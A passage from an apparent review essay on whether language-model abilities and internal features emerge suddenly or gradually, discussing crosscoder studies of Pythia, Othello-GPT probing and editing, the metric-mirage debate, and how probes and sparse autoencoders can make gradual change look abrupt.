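For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from sparse dictionaries that span many checkpoints. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features for all of them:

activation at checkpoint t ≈ Dₜz

Here *z* measures how strongly each feature is active on a given token and is the same for every checkpoint. Dₜ contains each feature's direction vector at checkpoint *t*. If a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks its vector there to nearly zero, so the vector's length measures the feature's strength.

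In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. To check their measure of strength, they trained separate probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The stronger a feature was, as measured by the crosscoder, the lower the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87.

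Some features were already present in the randomly initialised network and gradually faded. Most of the rest began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and reached full strength at widely different times. Also around step 1,000, most features' directions shifted by almost a right angle, then rotated slowly from then on.

The loss was already falling fast before step 1,000, when few lasting features had formed. Ge and colleagues found that the models were learning during this period how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Features started to form in large numbers only after the loss came close to the lowest value that such statistics alone allow. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pre-training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

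The evidence partly supports both views. Most features share a turning point that looks like sudden emergence, though 32 checkpoints are too few to show exactly how sharp it was. Development after that point was more gradual and much more varied. Ge and colleagues measured how long each feature took to grow from its first appearance to its peak, and found that some formed abruptly and others slowly.

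Simpler features tended to peak earlier. Ge and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between complexity and peak time was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The order was clearer for features with a known function. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help complete repeated patterns, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction circuit, in which the induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head.

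More surprisingly, the induction features emerged much later than the induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' large models, and over a far wider range of steps. Those heads formed at what would be roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models differ and a head is not a feature. The heads may form quickly, and features that use them may then develop over most of training. The same ability would then look sudden in the attention heads and gradual in the features.

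Ge and colleagues tested whether these features affect Pythia-160M's behaviour on three tasks, including subject–verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", for example, the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". They estimated each feature's contribution at every checkpoint and then removed the features that contributed most. Removing a few tens of features, out of a dictionary of 98,304, was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to recover it.

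The features behind subject–verb agreement also changed during training. Features for plural nouns appeared first. Later features marked phrases such as "near the desk" or detected where such a phrase ends, and three of these were the largest contributor at different points in training. The circuit seems to have improved repeatedly as better features replaced earlier ones. This pattern supports coalescence more directly than the timing of individual features does, although the tasks are simple and the model is small.

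Crosscoders need more memory and computation for each checkpoint they include. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) limits both by comparing only two or three checkpoints at a time, which takes 6 to 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Comparing two checkpoints can show that a feature appeared between them, but not how quickly it developed.

Other evidence comes from questions that a model still gets wrong. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a transformer with 30 million parameters to follow chains of relations in an artificial world. For symbolic questions that the model still got wrong, a probe identified the right answer out of 40 in 10.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for an untrained copy. For questions written in something closer to English, the probe scored only 5.6%, barely above the 4.8% from guessing according to how common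 each answer was.

The activations contained a weak trace of the answer before the model could produce it. Lam-Muir could not establish whether this trace grew during training. Questions leave the test group as soon as the model answers them correctly, so a change in the probe's score might only reflect which questions remained. This small, single-author study supports the existence of a precursor but not its gradual growth.

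### "Slow emergence"

The gradual view also has a theoretical argument about scale, where evidence from checkpoints is least helpful. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) accept that abilities emerge as models and datasets grow together. They argue that emergence often looks fast because scale is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and that "slow emergence" would be a better term because most tasks improve gradually.

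Their theory starts from an empirical scaling law for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove, since a text can often continue in several ways. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, which comes from the model's errors. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. Increasing both quantities tenfold reduces the total by only 7% but halves the excess. A small percentage change in the total loss can therefore accompany a large change in what the model has learned.

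Arora and Goyal then assume that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and that the excess loss tracks how often the model fails simple comprehension questions about the text. They extend this to combinations of skills by joining two pieces of text and counting the pair as a failure if the model fails on either. This roughly doubles the failure rate, but the joined text now tests pairs of skills. If scaling up has halved the original failure rate, the two effects cancel, and the larger model's guaranteed performance on pairs of skills is the same as the smaller model's on single skills.

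Each further tenfold increase doubles the number of skills that the model can combine at the same level. There are far too many of these combinations for the model to have seen most of them in training. On this account, new abilities keep appearing without any special event in training.

The argument is about competence, though, not internal structure. It starts from the smooth scaling law and derives a guarantee for most skills, not a growth curve for each one. Every skill could jump at its own scale and the average would still be smooth. "Slow emergence" is a fair description of aggregate performance, but it may not describe a particular circuit.

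### Hindsight and unusual training conditions

The clearest progress measures require knowledge of the finished model. To calculate restricted loss at epoch 3,000, Nanda and colleagues needed to know which five frequencies the model would use at the end of training. They acknowledge that their measures apply to small networks on one task, and that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

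The same measure may not even apply to another network that learns addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different architectures and training settings lead to different circuits. One-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (this would be 56 for addition modulo 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

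Models also grok modular multiplication, but the usual frequency analysis found every frequency present and no simple pattern. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the disorder came from using an analysis that didn't suit the network's method, which turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, and both 3⁵ and 12 leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A frequency analysis designed for multiplication shows a few clean frequencies in the same network. A researcher who had tracked the network with the measure for addition could have missed the structure and concluded that it appeared suddenly.

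Grokking also occurs under conditions unlike pre-training. Nanda and colleagues trained their addition model on about 3,800 examples for 40,000 epochs. Language models, as Arora and Goyal point out, are often trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, so they have much less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later. When Nanda and colleagues gave their model enough data, the long gap between training and test performance disappeared and both losses fell sharply together, so the plateau that made the hidden growth so easy to see was partly a result of scarce data.

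## The case that emergence means a new level of description

The sudden and gradual views disagree about how fast structure forms. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that emergence doesn't require an abrupt change. On their account, an ability is emergent if the network has formed new high-level variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations, however long those variables took to form.

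### Coarse-graining and screening off

Their main example is a fluid. A gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, and a full microscopic description needs the position and momentum of every one. Fluid dynamics ignores the individual molecules and predicts the flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for replacing many small-scale quantities with a few aggregate ones.

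It works because the bulk quantities screen off the molecules. To someone who already knows the bulk quantities, the position of a particular molecule is almost no help in predicting the flow:

P(future | coarse variables, microscopic details) ≈ P(future | coarse variables)

Many coarse variables fail this test. For example, the average of all the activations in a language model is nearly useless for predicting the next token.

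Krakauer and colleagues think the point of Anderson's *More Is Different*, the essay that the 2022 survey of emergent abilities drew on, is the need for new variables. The laws that govern particles have symmetries, such as treating all positions alike, but large collections of particles often settle into states that break them, and physicists need new variables to describe those states. A solid, for example, is rigid, so a push on one face moves all its atoms together. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, quotes Anderson's view that the simple laws of physics do not contain this rigidity, although it follows from them. Krakauer and colleagues complain that almost all discussion of emergence in language models has lost Anderson's point about new variables.

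### Five conditions

They apply the word "emergence" when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. *Scaling*: adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
2. *Criticality*: a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces the new organisation.
3. *Compression*: the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
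4. *Novel bases*: the system discovers an internal "alphabet" that it uses to encode regularities.
5. *Generalisation*: abilities that arise from one task help to solve different tasks.

A sudden change is relevant to only one of the five, and even there the change must lead to a new description. Krakauer and colleagues consider the result of Chen and colleagues' BERT study a candidate for emergence because the drop in loss came with a syntactic structure that seems to allow a simpler description. They give less weight to jumps in benchmark accuracy. Unlike temperature, which is a single number, the "scale" of a language model combines a vast body of text with billions of interdependent parameters. A jump in accuracy alone doesn't show that anything inside the model has reorganised.

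Training creates a further difficulty. Krakauer and colleagues call a system "knowledge-out" when simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz is an example, with electrical properties that no one designed and no process selected. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from complicated surroundings, so their complex behaviour may only reflect what they absorbed. In the extreme case, a model would match every detail of its environment and not need a coarse-grained version.

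Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask for more evidence in knowledge-in systems, where they want researchers to show both a local mechanism and the global property it produces. In a flock, each bird stays near its neighbours without crowding them and matches their direction, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. To find the local mechanism in a language model, researchers have to look inside the network.

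### Slow but emergent, sudden but not

On this account, a structure can coalesce slowly and still be emergent. The circuit for modular addition took thousands of epochs to form, but in the finished model, keeping only its five frequencies gave a lower loss than using the full output. Those frequencies come close to screening off everything else, so there is a good case for calling the circuit emergent.

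A sudden gain in performance also isn't necessarily emergent. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that doesn't work until its final control loop is added, at which point its performance jumps.

Physics has similar cases. McKenzie defines an emergent property differently, as one that a system's parts lack, but also finds that a sudden jump is a poor guide to whether a property is emergent. When water boils, its density changes abruptly. But a physicist who varies pressure as well as temperature can turn the liquid into a gas without any jump, and McKenzie concludes that liquid and gas differ only in degree. Glasses, by contrast, gradually acquire new properties as they cool.

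### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known test case for language models is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current state of the board, and a single move can change many squares.

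Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and was not given the rules or a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, they trained another model without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That model's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

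They then trained probes to detect whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, but nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the model. Li and colleagues' results partly answer this worry, since the same kind of probe misclassified about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network.

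Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave a better answer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of black or white, and a linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. The board had looked nonlinear only because of the old labels. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. This is the XOR problem again, and a linear probe can't solve it even if the activations contain both whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine".

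### Changing the board

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square of it while the model was running. They adjusted the activation x by gradient descent until the probe read the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error relative to the new board and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at successive layers, because later layers also use earlier activations that still encode the old board. Nanda and colleagues instead added α times the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer.

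If the new board has N legal moves, the model's N most probable moves should match them. Both teams counted the illegal moves that the model included and the legal ones that it missed:

| Edit | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
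| Flip a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and achieved near-perfect control over which moves the model treated as legal.

Krakauer and colleagues cite both teams' work but write that there was "only weak evidence" that the board representation is causally responsible for the model's legal moves. This is hard to accept as a claim about whether the representation influences the moves. The results on unreachable boards are especially persuasive evidence that it does, because no legal game leads to those boards and so the model can't have memorised what to do there.

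Editing the model's internal board changes the moves it predicts, but the model may not always rely on that board when nobody interferes. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common as the game went on. Near the end most squares are full, so the model may use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore probably has several circuits for finding legal moves. There is strong evidence that the board is one cause of its predictions, but late in the game other information in the model may affect them even when the board is held fixed.

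### A bag of heuristics

Another objection draws on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report by Lin and colleagues (2024), which argues that the model works out the board using many independent local rules instead of one short algorithm. One rule is that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule also fires when B4 already belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

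Legal moves also seem to depend on local patterns. Neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detected 75% of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. Short decision trees explained 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Krakauer and colleagues cite the earlier report as a reason to doubt that the model's internal board is as compressed as it first seemed.

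Lin and colleagues call the bag of heuristics their best guess and can't rule out that the model has also learned a succinct algorithm. One reader replied that any program looks like a set of unrelated local checks when its steps run in parallel. If a short procedure could generate all the checks, they might still amount to an algorithm. Working out the board move by move can take 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers, so a collection of local rules may be close to the best it can do.

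Even if the objection is right, it concerns how the model arrives at the board, and a coarse variable can have messy causes, as the pressure of a gas does. It matters more here whether the board is enough to predict what happens next. Singh and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing rule-like neurons with decision trees that received only the board, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. The model's accuracy stayed high, but it fell sharply when they replaced the same neurons with their average activations. The details that the trees left out therefore made little difference. This is good evidence of screening off, though only for the neurons that the trees could describe.

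Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting the conditions of compression and novel bases. It represents the board as 64 squares, each with three possible states, and later layers use this representation to find legal moves. It only partly meets the condition of generalisation, because it can handle impossible boards but has just one task. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) similarly objects that the board representation applies only to the training domain, and adds that discovering the representation does not explain how it arose.

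The evidence for scaling and criticality is weaker. According to Singh and colleagues, later research found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and the representation was stronger in deeper models. That looks more like gradual strengthening than a size threshold. The editing experiments used only fully trained models, so they can't show whether the representation formed suddenly or gradually during training.

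### Too strict or too loose

Krakauer and colleagues also write that people would hardly call a global property emergent if extensive training "programs" it. Taken literally, this could exclude everything a language model learns. But training often produces properties that nobody specified. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, note that researchers discover these models' emergent behaviours more often than they engineer them. Othello-GPT's training objective rewarded correct predictions of moves and included nothing about a board.

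In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) goes further and argues that neural networks are emergent in the same sense as complex natural systems. Their abilities come from many simple neurons acting together, and in practice nobody can derive the network's behaviour from that of its individual neurons.

Krakauer and colleagues probably don't intend the strict reading, since their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking, which is a product of evolution. They also have a good reply to Havlík. A network might be impossible to predict from its neurons because it has no simpler high-level description, and on their account it would not be emergent.

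The definition may instead be too broad. Every useful classifier discards detail, and Krakauer and colleagues accept that all engineered systems must screen off irrelevant microscopic facts. Learned abstractions may also be common. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. If every such abstraction counts as emergent, calling an abstraction emergent adds little to calling it learned.

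The best reply is that screening off requires much more than a successful probe. A truth direction that works for recalled facts but fails when the model must compute an intermediate result doesn't screen off the rest of the network. This requirement excludes many features that researchers can detect, but it doesn't settle borderline cases. Krakauer and colleagues require at least one of the five conditions to hold, but they don't specify how much shorter or how accurate a description must be. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether its representation of the board is emergent.

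### Levers

Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence matters partly because high-level descriptions "provide levers for control and design". Without them, people could influence a system only through its smallest parts. They describe an experiment in which humans and monkeys learned associations between symbols by trial and error, and neurons in the hippocampus came to represent the hidden context behind those associations. People who were given a spoken explanation formed the same kind of representation within minutes.

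The edits to Othello-GPT are a simple example of this kind of control. Adding a vector to the activations flips a disc in the model's internal representation of the board and changes which moves it predicts, without altering any of its 25 million parameters.

But a variable that helps predict a system's behavior may not be one that people can use to control it. Interest rates and unemployment both help economists predict recessions. A central bank can set an interest rate, but nobody can set unemployment directly. Similarly, a feature may help researchers predict what a language model will do without giving them a way to control it.

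## Whether the jump lies in the model or in the measurement

A score can jump even when the model improves smoothly. Researchers first debated this effect in benchmark results, but probes and feature dictionaries can also make gradual change look sudden.

### Exact match and small test sets

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that reported emergent abilities may come from the researcher's choice of metric. A researcher can often create a jump with one metric and remove it with another, using the same model outputs.

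Their argument starts with a model whose loss on each token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, *N*, grows:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

Here *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability that the model gives to the correct token is p = exp(−loss), which therefore rises smoothly. Now suppose that an answer has *L* tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right independently of the others, then:

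exact match = p^L

Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves. For answers of ten tokens it gives:

| Probability of each token being right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 removes two errors per answer on average but barely changes the exact-match rate. An increase from 0.80 to 0.98 removes slightly fewer errors, yet it raises the exact-match rate from about 0.11 to 0.82.

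On a logarithmic axis, though, exact match shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. If α is −1, then *p* = exp(−c/N), and exact match on ten tokens is exp(−10c/N), the value of *p* for a model one tenth the size. The curve therefore moves right by one power of ten. The ability seems to appear suddenly because smaller models often get single tokens right but almost never a whole answer. With α = −1, the rise from 10% to 90% spans about 1.3 powers of ten, which is gradual by the test used earlier. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition roughly fit the formula with α between −0.8 and −0.9, so even the standard example of a jump may be gradual, although three models are too few to rule out a jump between them.

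Small test sets make the problem worse. At p = 0.5, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped as models got larger when the answer had four or five digits. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

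They also analysed results from BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. Reported jumps occurred under only 4 of its 39 preferred metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of them. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This concentration is less striking if most BIG-Bench results use those two metrics anyway. In a more direct test, the jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

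Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. As networks that compress and reconstruct images grew, their average error fell smoothly. The improvement looked like a jump when the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off. Image classifiers also seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they scored a point only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

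These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps seen in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that these models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told HAI, Stanford's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where performance remains discontinuous. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports three text-generation tasks with a jump under every metric BIG-Bench provides, including several that give partial credit. But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score. One of those metrics was a version of ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference texts. In simulations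 by Schaeffer and colleagues, a related version fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.1.

Edit distance is also flawed, because it ignores the size of an error. If the right answer is 4,237, then 4,238 and 9,237 are both one digit wrong, although the second is out by 5,000. A model could also get more digits right without learning to add. For example, the last digit of a sum doesn't depend on carrying, so a model could improve on that digit while still unable to carry. The smooth improvement in the score would then reflect a simpler skill, and the mechanism for carrying could still form suddenly.

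### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against a model's training loss instead of its size and found thresholds that remained under continuous metrics. Their main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets. Models of different sizes scored similarly when their losses were equal, and another 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch, largely followed the same curves.

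On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these contained exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese), and two contained math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer also began to rise only when loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but before that threshold it was no better than the 0.75 a model gets by giving each of the four options equal probability. A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others, has an expected Brier score of 1.02. It can improve to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. A smooth Brier curve, such as LaMDA's, therefore doesn't establish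 that knowledge grew smoothly.

This is good evidence of a threshold but weaker evidence of a jump, because performance climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. Du and colleagues also didn't apply continuous metrics to the word problems, where exact match on the final answer could keep scores near zero while the separate steps improved. For the exam questions, the threshold might mark when models learn the multiple-choice format, although scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved steadily from the start. Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions explains the difference. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenizer.

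### Averages that hide change

A score can also stay flat because some questions get easier for a model while others get harder. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models and divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a continuous score based on the probability of the right option relative to the others.

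As training compute increased below the threshold, performance on the hardest questions fell and then began to recover, while performance on the easiest questions rose and then fell. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. Near the threshold, performance on the easy questions started rising again, and the average then improved quickly. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in six tasks. Under their continuous score, overall performance improved smoothly on one of the six, a set of questions in Persian, but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic.

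One hard question shows why a somewhat better model might do worse. It asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics, and the correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the negation does worse on this question than one that guesses.

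Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They rated difficulty by the average score of all the models below the threshold, then plotted the trends of those same models. If the smallest models spread their probability evenly and somewhat larger ones share an arbitrary bias toward certain options, questions on which that bias is wrong will end up in the hard group. Scores in that group will then fall at first as model size increases, even if the models have learned nothing about the subject. Difficulty ratings from people would avoid this problem.

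Wu and Lo also fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold. The average of the two curves predicted the later rise better than a standard S-shaped fit to accuracy. The forecast wasn't fully blind, because they located the threshold by eye and chose the types of curve after seeing the pattern.

Continuous metrics may not make performance predictable either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks across five model families. They first measured the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this correlated with training compute at more than 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40%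 when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options. It stayed about the same with the Brier score and fell further with accuracy.

The wrong options make the score less predictable. Suppose a question has two options, and scaling up the model raises the probability of the right one from 0.02 to 0.04. If the probability of the wrong one rises from 0.01 to 0.08, the right option's share falls from 67% to 33%, and the model switches to the wrong answer. To predict the score, researchers must therefore predict both probabilities. This weakens the original advice to use a continuous metric such as the Brier score, but a score can be hard to predict and still change gradually.

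### The luck of the seed

Most studies of scale train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that this can make a gradual change in the odds of success look like a fixed threshold.

Suppose a training run either learns a skill and scores 90%, or fails and scores 5%. As models grow, the chance of success rises in even steps:

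| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average rises in a straight line, but no single run scores near 47.5%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%. Another researcher could do the same and see the jump at a different size. There is a 41% chance that the score goes up and down instead.

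Zhao and colleagues found this kind of pattern in small transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They trained 200 models of each size with different random seeds and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did not. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the average score changed more smoothly and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually.

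To check that exact match had not created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over answers. This measure is continuous, but unlike an average over all tokens, it doesn't hide a rare mistake. The two groups remained. The distribution itself also changed abruptly, with highly successful runs first appearing at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Successful runs became the majority only in larger models, so a study with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

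The researchers couldn't afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about 500 million parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that score when MMLU made up only 10% of the mixture.

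Guessing gives 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, which separated some low-scoring copies that accuracy did not distinguish. The distribution of ordinary language-modelling loss across the 80 copies had a single peak, so the split was specific to the task.

These results support part of the sudden view, because individual models ended up either with the skill or without it, and the difference remained clear on a continuous metric. They count against the idea that a skill becomes learnable only at the model size where researchers first observe it. But Zhao and colleagues compared finished models and didn't examine their circuits, so the mechanism could still have formed gradually during a successful run.

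### Jumps in probes and dictionaries

Measurements of a model's internal representations can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Othello-GPT's board has 64 squares, and a linear probe can read each of them with 99.6% accuracy. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would read the whole board correctly 77% of the time. With 98% accuracy per square, it would do so only 27% of the time, and with 95% only 4%. A researcher who counted only perfectly read boards would see a jump when accuracy per square had risen by a few percentage points.

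Ordinary probe accuracy can hide growth at both ends. Take a probe for truth, and let δ be the distance between the average true statement and the average false one along the probe's direction, in standard deviations. If both groups are equally large and follow normal distributions with the same spread, then:

accuracy = Φ(δ/2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At δ = 0.2, accuracy is 54%, which researchers can't reliably distinguish from chance with 200 test statements. At δ = 4 it is already 98%, so doubling the distance again would barely raise it. Accuracy can therefore seem to be at chance when a weak precursor is already present, and level off while the structure is still strengthening.

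The probe's capacity also matters. Kendiukhov warns that a powerful probe may compute a property itself or memorise the labels. Its accuracy could then be high at every checkpoint, even if the model acquired the property suddenly. Memorising is easier with wider models. In the largest Pythia model, where an activation has 5,120 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels for 5,000 training examples, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

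A cut-off for whether a feature is "on" works like the cut-off for reconstructed images. Suppose a feature's activations on relevant tokens have a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher counts the feature as on when its activation is above 5. If the average activation rises from 3 to 7, it has little more than doubled, but the share of those tokens on which the feature is on rises from 2% to 98%. The sharpness of that change depends on how widely the activations vary around their average, which is unrelated to how fast the model learned.

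Sparse autoencoders have a cut-off built into their training objective. For a single feature with true strength *a* and a dictionary direction of length 1, the objective is (a − z)² + λz, and the best non-negative value of *z* is:

z = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 1, a feature whose strength grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gets recorded values of 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The recorded values miss the first half of its growth, so the feature seems to appear suddenly. The crosscoders that Ge and colleagues used to follow features through pre-training have a similar penalty, so some features may have started forming earlier than the crosscoders indicated. The error of their separate probes generally fell as the recorded strength grew, which partly addresses this concern.

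A dictionary's size creates another threshold. Suppose it has room for 1,000 features, and training fills it with those that most reduce the reconstruction error. A feature that slowly rises from 1,100th to 900th in importance will be missing from the earlier dictionary and present in the later one. A larger dictionary can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones, which then look new. Barez and colleagues list both feature splitting and instability across random seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. A feature found only in the later of two separately trained dictionaries might therefore reflect a change in the dictionary without a corresponding change in the model.

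Continuous statistics don't answer the metric objection if they are calculated from all-or-nothing data. Hong and Hong offer their small Shakespeare model as an answer because several continuous statistics changed at the same time, but they calculated those statistics from all-or-nothing counts of correct words.

A sharp curve can also come from the model itself. An attention head turns its matching scores into shares of attention with an exponential function. If one of 100 positions has a score 2 higher than the rest, it gets 7% of the attention, and if its score is 6 higher, it gets 80%. The share rises more steeply than the score, and it determines how much information the head copies from that position, so the nonlinearity is part of the model's mechanism.

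### What a fair internal metric needs

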